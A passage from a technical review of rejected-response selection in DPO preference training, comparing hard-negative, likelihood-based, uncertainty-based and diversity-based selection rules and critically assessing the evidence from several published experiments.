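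Here $Z_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. The natural loss is $-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not change during training, the gradient of this loss is $-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_w) + \nabla \log Z_\theta(x)$. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives

$$\nabla \log Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}\, \nabla r_\theta(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

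Each training step thus raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers the rewards of other responses in proportion to their probability under $p_\theta$. One response drawn from $p_\theta$ gives an unbiased estimate of the second term and has the same role as the rejected response in DPO.

Drawing exact samples from such a distribution usually takes too much computation. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, uses samples from a short approximate procedure instead. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference learning and draws the rejected responses from the model's distribution.

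With DPO's own reward, $r_\theta = \beta \log q_\theta$, the distribution $p_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}$. At the first step $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same, so $p_\theta$ is the model's own distribution. At later steps it is a blend of the two, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reference policy has most of the weight.

The derivation gives only limited support for choosing the model's most confident errors. In the derivation, rejected responses are drawn in proportion to their probability, and a developer already does this by sampling the candidate pool from the model. Picking at random from the wrong answers in that pool would therefore follow the derivation at the first step. Picking the wrong answer with the lowest surprisal would count likelihood twice, once in the sampling and again in the selection.

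The derivation better supports selecting by likelihood when the candidates come from other models or an old dataset. Such a pool can contain many responses that the model in training would hardly ever write, and selecting the likely ones brings the rejected responses closer to the distribution in the formula.

### Selecting by reward

Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), the method of Zou and colleagues, uses the same exponential form as Robinson and colleagues, but with reward in place of similarity. It draws one rejected response for each prompt, with probability

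$$q(y) = \frac{e^{\gamma r(y)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r(y_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the score from a separate reward model, the sum runs over the rejected candidates, and $\gamma$ is a setting. Applied to the four wrong answers in the previous section's invented pool, which have mean rewards of 1.0, 0.5, −2.0 and −0.5, the formula gives these chances of selection:

| $\gamma$ | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
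| −5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Zou and colleagues introduce $\gamma$ as greater than 1, but in their experiments they raise it from −5 to 5 during training. The rule therefore favours the worst responses for the first half of training. Their results are evidence for moving from easy to hard rejected responses, but don't show how well hard ones work from the start.

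The theoretical argument for HPS is that a model that prefers the best response to its closest competitor must also prefer it to all the others. Zou and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $\gamma$, training maximises the gap between the best response and that competitor. However, the competitor in their proof is the response with the highest implicit reward under the model being trained, while $q$ selects responses using the external reward model, so the argument holds only if the same response ranks highest under both rewards.

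The main experiment fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues with human preferences, after adding 100 generated responses to each prompt. The baseline was DPO with the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. HPS raised the margin $m$, DPO's own log-probability ratio, from 0.349 to 2.723. But a different reward model scored the outputs almost the same, at 0.431 for the baseline and 0.430 for HPS. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the scores were 0.417 for the baseline and 0.407 for HPS.

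A large margin shows that the model separates two given responses, not that it writes better ones, though Zou and colleagues take it as a sign of less harmful output. Their comparisons of actual outputs are more useful. Twenty people rated answers to 30 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. HPS averaged 3.93, the baseline 3.82, and the model before preference training 3.63. On HH-RLHF, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged HPS better than the baseline in 58.7% of comparisons and worse in 13.6%.

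Some of the larger margin may come from a change in the loss. HPS multiplies the rejected response's term by up to $N$, the number of rejected candidates. With 100 of them, a pair's weight at the first step can reach about $0.99\beta$, compared with $0.5\beta$ in ordinary DPO, so training can push harder regardless of which response is rejected. This would fit another result, in which increasing the pool from 5 responses to 100 raised the HPS margin from 0.600 to 2.723 while the reward score stayed between 0.430 and 0.432. But a larger pool also contains harder candidates, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

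### Selecting by likelihood

M3PO, a rule that combines quality and probability, comes closer to the case for rejecting confident errors. Gao and colleagues, who proposed it, want the model to distinguish answers that look plausible from answers that are right. They sample the candidates with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely token, so that the pool contains both plausible mistakes and good answers.

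The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of likelihood in the score. Setting $\alpha = 0$ restores the usual pairing of the best response with the worst, which in the invented pool would reject D instead of C. Any benefit from using likelihood is therefore the difference in results between a nonzero $\alpha$ and $\alpha = 0$. Gao and colleagues report that M3PO beats supervised fine-tuning, ordinary DPO and DPO with reward-model pairs on every measure they used, with gains they call "slight but consistent". These comparisons test the whole method, which also takes its chosen responses from 32 candidates scored by a strong external model.

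Another rule is to reject the wrong answer whose log-probability under the reference policy is closest to that of the chosen response. In the invented pool, the chosen response has a log-probability of −30, so the rule would reject B, which has −24. Because the rule compares total log-probabilities, it tends to avoid pairs of very different lengths. But it finds a confident error only if the chosen response is likely. If the chosen response came from another model and had a log-probability of −150, the rule would reject E, which the trained model would almost never write.

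Uncertainty can also determine how much a pair counts after selection. In Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, the loss for each pair has a weight

$$w = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\tau_w}{1+\bar{u}},\ w_{\min},\ 1\Big)$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average uncertainty of the two responses, $\tau_w$ and $w_{\min}$ are settings, and "clip" keeps the result between $w_{\min}$ and 1. Pairs with more uncertainty have less influence on the model. That sounds like support for confident errors, but the uncertainty here is not the model's token entropy or surprisal. Abas and colleagues break each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them. They then measure how much the graph changes when they extract it repeatedly, and how unsure a verifier is about each claim. A wrong response can get a low uncertainty simply because its claims are clearly false, even if the model would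 be unlikely to produce it.

Abas and colleagues report improvements over DPO on every task they tested, with the largest on mathematics, reasoning and question answering. Their method weights preference pairs and also adds a reward for well-structured reasoning to the DPO margin, so the gains reflect both changes together. Weighting pairs also does not settle which response to reject.

### Hardness through sampling temperature

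A developer can also get more confident errors without computing a score, by lowering the sampling temperature. The model then samples fewer unlikely tokens over a long response, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones to which it assigns a high probability.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, which compares language models to search engines. A search engine often has a fast retriever that finds candidate documents and a slower ranker that orders them. Jin and colleagues treat the language model as the retriever and the reward model as the ranker, and borrow the practice of training retrievers on irrelevant documents that are hard to tell from relevant ones.

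They trained Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In three rounds of DPO, the chosen response was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four sources, listed from easiest to hardest:

1. A response to a random prompt from a general dataset.
2. A response to a different GSM8K problem.
3. An incorrect response to the same problem, sampled at a temperature of 1.
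4. An incorrect response to the same problem, sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

The final model did better on the GSM8K test set when the rejected responses were harder. Much of this ranking has little to do with confidence, because a response to another problem differs from a wrong answer to the same problem in topic as well as likelihood, and the model can learn to avoid it without getting better at arithmetic. The best evidence for rejecting confident errors is the comparison between temperatures of 0.7 and 1, where both rejected responses are wrong answers to the same problem.

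Even that comparison may not isolate the effect of likelihood, because the two training sets could also contain different problems. A problem can supply a rejected response only if the model gets it wrong at least once. At a low temperature, this happens mostly on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, while a higher temperature also produces occasional mistakes on problems the model can usually solve.

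Jin and colleagues also varied the temperature for open-ended questions. They trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions. Lowering the temperature improved the trained models down to about 1 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma, but lowering it further made them worse. At very low temperatures, the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt were too similar to tell apart.

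A temperature of 0.7 worked best on GSM8K, but Mistral's results on AlpacaEval 2 were already getting worse below 1. One likely reason is the difference in graders. A checker can detect a real difference between two almost identical solutions if one ends in 18 and the other in 19. When a reward model ranks two almost identical essays, the difference in score may be mostly noise. The best temperature also depends on the rest of the method. For their main results, Jin and colleagues searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 0.8, the lowest in the range, for the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

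Those main results are not evidence for rejecting high-reward responses, even though hard negatives are one of the three principles behind the method. In each round, Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses and took the rejected ones from the two or three with the lowest rewards. The sampling temperature made the ten responses fairly hard by likelihood, but the rejected ones were the easiest of them by reward. Anyone who cites the paper for "hard negatives" should say whether they mean hard by likelihood or by reward.

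Another of their experiments is some evidence against the view that rejected responses should be as likely as possible under the current model. Training Gemma on responses from the current round alone gave a win rate of 66.6% against the benchmark's reference answers. Adding responses from all previous rounds raised it to 72.5%, although older responses are generally less likely under the current model. But the older responses also enlarged the pool, so the chosen responses may have been better.

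### Near misses in multiple-choice questions

The idea of learning from near misses is older than contrastive learning. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trace it to Patrick Winston's 1970 thesis on how a program could learn concepts from examples. They report that a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a right one. If this applied to DPO, it would be a strong argument for choosing rejected responses carefully.

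Their method is quite different from DPO. They train two small add-ons to the same base model, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with incorrect answers. Both use ordinary training that raises the probability of the given text. To answer a multiple-choice question, they compute for each option

$$\text{score}(a) = \log p^{+}(a \mid x) - \log p^{-}(a \mid x)$$

where $p^{+}$ comes from the add-on for correct answers and $p^{-}$ from the one for incorrect answers, and pick the option with the highest score. They call this a likelihood-ratio model, or Likra. It lets them vary the number of right and wrong examples separately, which DPO's pairs don't allow. The drawback is that it cannot easily generate text, so all their tests use multiple-choice questions.

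On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral 7B started at 60% accuracy. Fine-tuning on up to 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and each doubling of the data added less than one point on average. With an equal number of incorrect answers, Likra reached 81%. Most of the rise came between 64 and 256 examples, which Hamdan and Yuret call a critical phase. Going from 64 incorrect answers to 128 added nearly 15 points with only eight more training updates.

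The model can't have learned much science from so few wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it had already learned the correct answers, but also gave a high probability to plausible wrong ones. Their measurements support this. Training on correct answers raised the probability of correct answers on the test questions, but barely lowered that of the most likely incorrect ones. The add-on trained on incorrect answers greatly raised the probability of plausible wrong options and lowered that of correct ones, even though its fine-tuning data contained no correct answers. Subtracting its score therefore made the plausible errors less likely.

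This is good evidence that training on good answers alone can leave plausible mistakes almost untouched, which is one part of the case for rejecting confident errors. But the tenfold figure compares wrong answers with right ones, not hard wrong answers with easy ones.

Hamdan and Yuret made that comparison in a separate experiment, pairing each training question with an incorrect option for the same question, an answer to a different ARC question, or an answer from an unrelated benchmark. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", these were "salt water", "reduce the energy requirements" and "is playing the piano". The plausible incorrect options worked best, but even answers from the unrelated benchmark brought accuracy to 70%, compared with 66% from correct answers alone.

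"Plausible" here means that the test's writer put the answer among the options. Hamdan and Yuret chose one of the wrong options at random, without checking how likely the model found it. Wrong options in the training set also resemble those in the test set, so the add-on may have learned to recognise them by style as well as by content. This is a bigger concern for the HellaSwag benchmark, where the same Mistral model went from 83% to 96%. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, while the right ones come from human text, so recognising machine-written text could be enough for a high score.

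The results may also not carry over to DPO because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response in the same model that has to generate the chosen one. Likra instead raises the probability of wrong answers in a separate add-on and subtracts it later, so training on wrong answers never changes the probabilities from the other add-on.

### Confident errors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Lu and colleagues came closer to testing the rule itself. They used DPO on generated solutions and explicitly required the rejected response to be a confident error. They used three versions of Qwen 2.5, each with 1.5 billion parameters: a general instruction-tuned model, the same model after they fine-tuned it on worked mathematics solutions, and a specialised mathematics model.

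One verifier compares a solution with a reference solution and gives six error scores, which cover the final answer, logical consistency, formulas and arithmetic, meaning, missing or redundant steps, and the order of steps. A weighted sum of the six gives an overall "wrongness" score, with weights of 0.25 for the final answer and 0.20 for logic. The model should be highly confident in a rejected response, which should also be close to a good solution but have a clear flaw in its structure or logic.

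One of the paper's examples is a problem about how much change John gets from $20 after buying four $3 notebooks at a 10% discount. The rejected solution correctly calculates a total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and answers $8.00. The verifier gives the solution 1.0 for the final answer, 0.41 for logic, and low scores for the rest. With the published weights, the solution's wrongness is 0.37.

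The main comparison is with DPO on random pairs, which used only the correctness of the final answer to decide which response was chosen and which was rejected. Both versions had the same number of training steps. Lu and colleagues repeated the random version with five random seeds and their own with three, and tested on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark with problems from several fields of mathematics. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with standard deviations across the seeds:

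| Model | Benchmark | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.4 |
| General | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 ± 0.5 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |

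The hard negatives beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all six rows, which is large compared with the variation between seeds. Random pairs lowered MATH accuracy for every model. These results would be strong evidence for rejecting confident errors if the two versions had differed only in confidence.

Confidence wasn't the only difference, and it may have played little part in the selection. The description of the method requires high confidence and gives examples, such as a large probability for the final answer, but sets no threshold. Lu and colleagues report starting with about 600,000 solutions, removing broken, trivially correct and hopelessly wrong ones, and forming about 10,000 pairs from the 280,000 that remained. The stated criteria for the rejected response at that last stage are a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one high score for structure or logic, with no mention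 of confidence.

Under those limits, the filter also excludes a solution whose only detectable error is a wrong final answer, because its wrongness is 0.25. Yet it can let through a solution that reaches the correct answer through badly flawed reasoning.

The weights on the pairs then work against confidence. Before rescaling, the weight is

$$w_{\text{raw}} = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100}$$

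where $c$ is the model's confidence in the final answer. Lower confidence and higher perplexity both increase the weight. Lu and colleagues thus say that they select errors in which the model is confident, but give more influence to those in which it is less so. Their weights run in the opposite direction to those in *TUR-DPO*, which reduce the influence of uncertain pairs, although the two papers measure uncertainty differently.

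The weights have a modest practical effect. Lu and colleagues compute $c$ as $\sigma(\log p)$, where $p$ is the mean token probability of the final answer. This equals $p/(1+p)$, so it cannot exceed 0.5. For example, two rejected responses might each have a wrongness of 0.5. If the confident one has $p = 0.95$ and a perplexity of 5, its raw weight is 1.06, and if the uncertain one has $p = 0.05$ and a perplexity of 100, its raw weight is 2.45. Lu and colleagues then divide by the batch average and shrink the differences to 30% of their size. In a batch of just these two, the final weights would be 0.88 and 1.12, so the uncertain error would count about 27% more than the confident one.

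Lu and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which model wrote the solutions. In some passages, they say they sampled them from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In others, they say the pool came from a public dataset of solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, and they leave sampling from the smaller model to future work. The perplexities typically range from 5 to 150, which would be surprisingly high for mathematics solutions that the smaller model had sampled itself. This suggests that the solutions came from the public dataset. If the larger model wrote them, many of the rejected responses were probably mistakes that the smaller model would seldom make, and the argument about "Sydney" and "Melbourne" would not apply to them.

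This could also explain why the random pairs did so badly. Jin and colleagues also paired one random correct response with one random incorrect response, but sampled both from the model they were training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. DPO on those pairs raised the model's accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K and from 23.3% to 25.0% on MATH. The models and training procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, but random rejection evidently doesn't have to reduce MATH accuracy. The baseline that Lu and colleagues beat may have been weak because of where its solutions came from.

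Lu and colleagues suggest that random pairs are noisy because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their verifier can remove such solutions from the chosen responses, so some of the improvement may come from this filtering. Their version also changed the rejected responses and the weights at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much, if any, of the fine-tuned model's 3.0-point gain on both benchmarks came from rejecting confident errors.

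## The case for rejecting what the model is unsure of

Active learning is the study of which examples to label when labels are expensive. Its main advice is to label the examples whose labels are hardest to predict, because a predictable label teaches little. For preference pairs, this means favouring comparisons in which either response could be preferred. Extending this advice to rejecting the responses a model is unsure of requires extra assumptions that often fail.

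### What one comparison can teach

Suppose a labeller is about to compare two responses, and the current reward model gives the first a probability $p$ of winning. The entropy of the outcome, in bits, is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This entropy is how much a learner finds out from the label on average. Its derivative, $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, is positive below $p = 1/2$ and negative above it, so the entropy peaks at $p = 1/2$, where the label provides one bit. At $p = 0.99$, the label provides 0.08 bits.

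Fisher information measures how much one label narrows the estimate of a quantity. For the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, it equals $p(1-p)$, which also peaks at $p = 1/2$.

| Reward gap | Probability that the better response wins | Outcome entropy (bits) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.018 |

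One label on a tie therefore gives about 14 times as much information about the gap as one label on a pair with a gap of 4. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from this intuition and argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to send to human labellers. The goal is a reward model that orders every pair correctly after as few labels as possible.

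That goal differs from choosing a rejected response because the entropy $h(p)$ averages over labels that might come back, while a developer who picks rejected responses has normally graded the candidates already. Once a checker has marked an answer wrong, what matters is how far that label departs from the model's prediction. In DPO, the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(\beta m)$, and a pair's weight is largest when the model is confidently wrong and this probability is near zero, not when it is one half.

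At the start of training, DPO assigns every pair a preference probability of one half, so ranking candidates by outcome entropy at that point requires a separate reward model.

The outcome of a comparison can be uncertain even when the model is confident in the rejected response. In the invented pool from earlier, the chosen response A has a mean reward of 2.0. The outcome entropy of comparing it with each wrong answer is 0.84 bits for B, 0.69 for C, 0.39 for E and 0.13 for D. The information argument, the best-known argument for learning from uncertainty, would therefore support rejecting B, which is the model's most confident error. A rule that rejects the response with the highest token entropy would instead pick D, whose loss to A is the easiest to predict.

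### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot remove

Researchers usually call uncertainty epistemic, or reducible, when the learner has too little information, and aleatoric, or irreducible, when the labels are noisy. For example, if two essays are equally good, labellers will split evenly no matter how many of them a developer asks.

With several reward models, the two can be separated. Let model $k$ predict that the first response wins with probability $p_k$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average prediction. Then

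$$h(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k) + I$$

The first term on the right is the noise that the models expect on average. The remainder, $I$, comes from their disagreement and measures how much a label would help show which model is right. If two models both predict 0.5 for a pair of responses, the total entropy is one bit and $I = 0$. If one predicts 0.95 and the other 0.05 for a second pair, the total is again one bit, but $I = 0.71$. A developer buying labels should spend the money on the second pair.

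Token entropy mixes uncertainty that training could fix with uncertainty that training should leave in place. Entropy may be high when a model chooses between "Canberra" and "Sydney" because it hasn't learned the capital of Australia. It may also be high at the start of an essay because there are hundreds of good first sentences. Rejecting the response with the highest mean entropy treats both cases alike, so on open-ended prompts it may penalise responses simply because there were many acceptable ways to word them.

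Zhao and Jun also distinguish how uncertain a reward gap is from whether that uncertainty matters. They put a confidence interval around the gap for each pair. A wide interval that lies entirely above zero leaves the size of the gap unclear but still shows which response is better, while a narrow interval that contains zero does not. Two standard criteria ignore this difference. G-optimal design reduces the widest interval, and D-optimal design reduces the overall volume of uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm instead labels the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty", which is half the interval's width minus the absolute value of the estimated gap.

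They prove that this can save many labels. In one constructed example there are $d$ independent pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap $\epsilon$. A rule based on width alone needs a number of labels that grows like $d/\epsilon^2$, because it spreads them over all the pairs, while their rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that no pair is an exact tie. If one were, the rule would settle all the other pairs and then use its remaining labels on the tied pair, which has no right answer.

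In the invented pool, with $c = 1$, A leads B by between 0.5 and 1.5, C by between 0.3 and 2.7, D by between 3.4 and 4.6, and E by between 1.8 and 3.2. None of these intervals contains zero, so every pair has negative remaining uncertainty and no label is needed. Developers with a reliable checker are usually in this position, so a rejected response can only help them through its effect on the model that writes the answers. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in a reward model carry over to that model.

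D-optimal design is still useful for choosing several rejected responses at once. If a vector $z$ describes how a rejected response differs from the chosen one, each comparison adds $p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$ to an information matrix, and the rule picks the set of comparisons that maximizes the matrix's determinant. Suppose two rejected responses both differ from the chosen one along $(1,0)$. The determinant is then zero because neither comparison provides information about the second direction. Replacing one of them with a response that differs along $(0,1)$ makes the determinant positive. The rule therefore avoids near-duplicates, while ranking by uncertainty alone does not.

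### Choosing prompts and pairs to label

Muldrew and colleagues applied active learning to DPO using two scores described earlier. They select prompts by predictive entropy and pairs of responses by the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for the two responses, which they call preference certainty. Their combined method narrows down the prompts by entropy, then filters the pairs by the gap. In each case, a labeller decides afterwards which response is rejected.

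Xu and colleagues compared these rules with random selection while developing COACT. They describe the certainty rule as favouring pairs where the model has low confidence in its preference. A rule that favoured large gaps would instead select pairs where the model has high confidence, and the useful ones would be those it had ordered wrongly.

In each of four rounds, every rule chose 300 pairs for labelling by GPT-5, which could see the reference answers. All rules used the same training procedure. The figures are percentages of correct answers after the last round, on GSM8K, MATH and WebInstruct, a set of physics questions:

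| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

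The combined rule beat random selection in five of the six rows, and by 3.3 points on average over all six. Entropy alone gained 1.1 points on average. This is reasonable evidence that uncertainty helps to decide what to label, but the results don't include a measure of variation between runs, and that variation could be large. With random selection, Llama's accuracy on WebInstruct was 7.1%, 4.7%, 5.1% and 9.6% in successive rounds, so a difference of one or two points after the fourth round means little.

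COACT also uses uncertainty to choose the rejected response, taking the answer that the fewest samples agree on. It reached 43.6% on GSM8K with Llama, above every rule in the table. But it also trains on pairs labelled by the model and on new questions the model wrote. When Xu and colleagues removed both additions, accuracy fell to 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct, all below the figures for Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule. COACT's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra training data, not from rejecting the least common answer alone.

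### When the most uncertain pairs come from the weakest models

Melikidze and colleagues got a much less favourable result for uncertainty with ActiveUltraFeedback, a system they used to compare several ways of picking a pair from 30 responses, each by a different open-weight model. After a rule picked two responses, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored each from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average became the chosen one.

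The InfoMax rule is based almost entirely on the active-learning argument. It picks the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability that one response beats the other. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) instead aims to find the best response while still exploring. It draws a random reward for each response from its estimated distribution and picks the response with the highest draw, then repeats this to pick the second response. MaxMinLCB also looks for strong responses, but uses pessimistic confidence bounds instead of random draws.

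Melikidze and colleagues proposed two rules meant to find pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) selects the responses with the highest and lowest random draws. DeltaUCB selects the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin, judged by the upper end of the confidence interval.

They used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The DPO column shows the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, in percentage points. The reward-model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model judges responses. The judge scores are averages over all pairs on the 1-to-5 scale.

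| Rule | DPO gain | Reward-model gain | Chosen response's score | Rejected response's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| DTS | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

For DPO, InfoMax did worse than random selection on all four benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to InfoMax repeatedly selecting small, older models, whose rewards were hard to predict because they sometimes wrote a good response but often failed. Recent large models nearly always got high scores, so their reward estimates were more certain and InfoMax favoured them less. As a result, even InfoMax's chosen responses scored almost a full point lower on average than random selection's. The experiment shows that picking uncertain pairs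 can work worse than picking at random, but it does not isolate the effect of an uncertain rejected response, because InfoMax made both responses in the pair worse.

DTS and MaxMinLCB failed for almost the opposite reason. Their chosen responses were excellent, but the rejected ones scored only 0.27 and 0.18 points lower, respectively. With gaps that small, the label depends on a tiny difference between the judge's scores, and training pushes down an answer almost as good as the one it pushes up. These near-ties are the pairs to collect according to the information argument. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that neither reducing uncertainty nor finding the best response is the right objective for building preference data.

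A test of the pool's composition supports their explanation. Restricting DRTS to the 15 largest models made the trained model substantially worse, but a pool of only the five largest and five smallest was competitive with all 30. Strong models alone apparently did not supply rejected responses that were bad enough.

InfoMax does better with reward models than with DPO, which makes sense because the information argument was made for reward models. Its reward-model gain was 1.9 points above random selection's, just short of the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. InfoMax may not actually be worse than DRTS and DeltaUCB on this task. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated those two rules with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, both lower than InfoMax's single result. The average DPO gains also fell, to 11.4 and 10.1 points,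 but remained far above those of InfoMax and random selection.

The ranking also depends on the training loss. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection and DTS did much better than they had with DPO, though only on large datasets. All of these experiments used the reward models' uncertainty, not that of the Tülu model being trained.

### Several rejected responses that cover different mistakes

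Another approach is to reject a varied set of responses instead of the most uncertain one. *AMPO* samples 32 responses from the model in training, takes the one with the highest reward as the chosen response, and picks several rejected ones for a loss that handles them all together. The stated aim is to balance probability, reward and difference in meaning. But its three selection rules use only rewards and embeddings:

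- BottomK takes the responses with the lowest rewards.
- Coreset sorts all the responses into clusters by meaning and takes the lowest-reward response from each cluster.
- Opt-Select looks for a set $S$ of rejected responses such that every bad response is close in meaning to one of them.

Opt-Select does this by minimising

$$\text{Cost}(S) = \sum_i e^{\bar{r} - r_i}\, \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of two responses. The reasoning is that lowering the probability of one response also lowers that of similar responses, so a few well-placed rejections can suppress a whole region. Probability enters only indirectly. If the model gives many similar answers, these appear many times in the sum and attract a rejected response, which is closer to rejecting common errors than to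 rejecting uncertain ones.

On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 50.8% with BottomK, 51.6% with Opt-Select and 52.4% with Coreset. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical prompts, its win rates were 35.3%, 37.9% and 39.4%. BottomK and Coreset use the same samples and rewards, so the difference between their results suggests that variety among the rejected responses helps. *AMPO* doesn't include random selection of rejected responses in its main comparison, so it doesn't show how much either rule improves on chance.

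Both rules that seek variety can also reject good answers. Coreset must reject one response from every cluster, even if all the answers in it are good. Opt-Select gives the worst possible response at most 2.7 times the weight of the best, because rewards in *AMPO* lie between 0 and 1. It may therefore reject a response in the middle of a large group of good answers. A developer could avoid this by removing acceptable responses before forming the clusters.

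### Entropy as a substitute for labels

*GEM* uses uncertainty for a different purpose. It is meant for fields such as medicine, where expert labels are scarce, and it uses entropy to decide which responses count as better. Starting from 3,000 preference pairs, it samples up to five reasoned answers per prompt and gives each the score

$$S(y) = -H_{\text{final}}(y) + \lambda\, H_{\text{top}}(y)$$

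Here $H_{\text{final}}$ and $H_{\text{top}}$ are the entropies described earlier, at the final answer and at the most uncertain tokens, and $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. So *GEM* picks rejected responses, often several per prompt, without checking whether they are wrong.

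With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that is uncertain during the reasoning but not at the end might have $H_{\text{top}} = 2.0$ and $H_{\text{final}} = 0.1$, which gives a score of 0.9. One that is uncertain in both places, with 2.0 and 1.2, scores −0.2. One that is confident throughout, with 0.4 and 0.1, scores 0.1. The average score is 0.27, so training would make the second and third answers less likely. *GEM* therefore supports rejecting uncertain final answers, but it also penalizes too much confidence in the reasoning.

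Removing the final-answer term reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K from 55.6% to 50.1%, while removing the reasoning term reduced it to 52.7%. The same removals reduced agreement with medical experts from 78.2% to 73.5% and 75.0%, respectively. These are signs that uncertainty about the final answer carries information about quality. But *GEM* did not compare its entropy ranking with a random ranking of the same answers. The version without entropy scoring, which reached 48.3% on GSM8K, was also trained without the sampled answers and with a different method, so some of the full version's advantage over it could come from training on more text.

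If the model explores several options and then settles firmly on "Sydney", *GEM* gives the answer a high score and trains the model to repeat it. An external grader would detect the error, but a developer who has one doesn't need entropy as a label.

### A nearby test on verified answers

A direct test of the case for rejecting uncertain responses would keep the prompts and chosen responses the same, and compare rejecting the wrong answer with the highest entropy against rejecting a random wrong answer. None of the experiments above does this. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because it compares several selection methods on the same pool of verified answers, but it does not use DPO.

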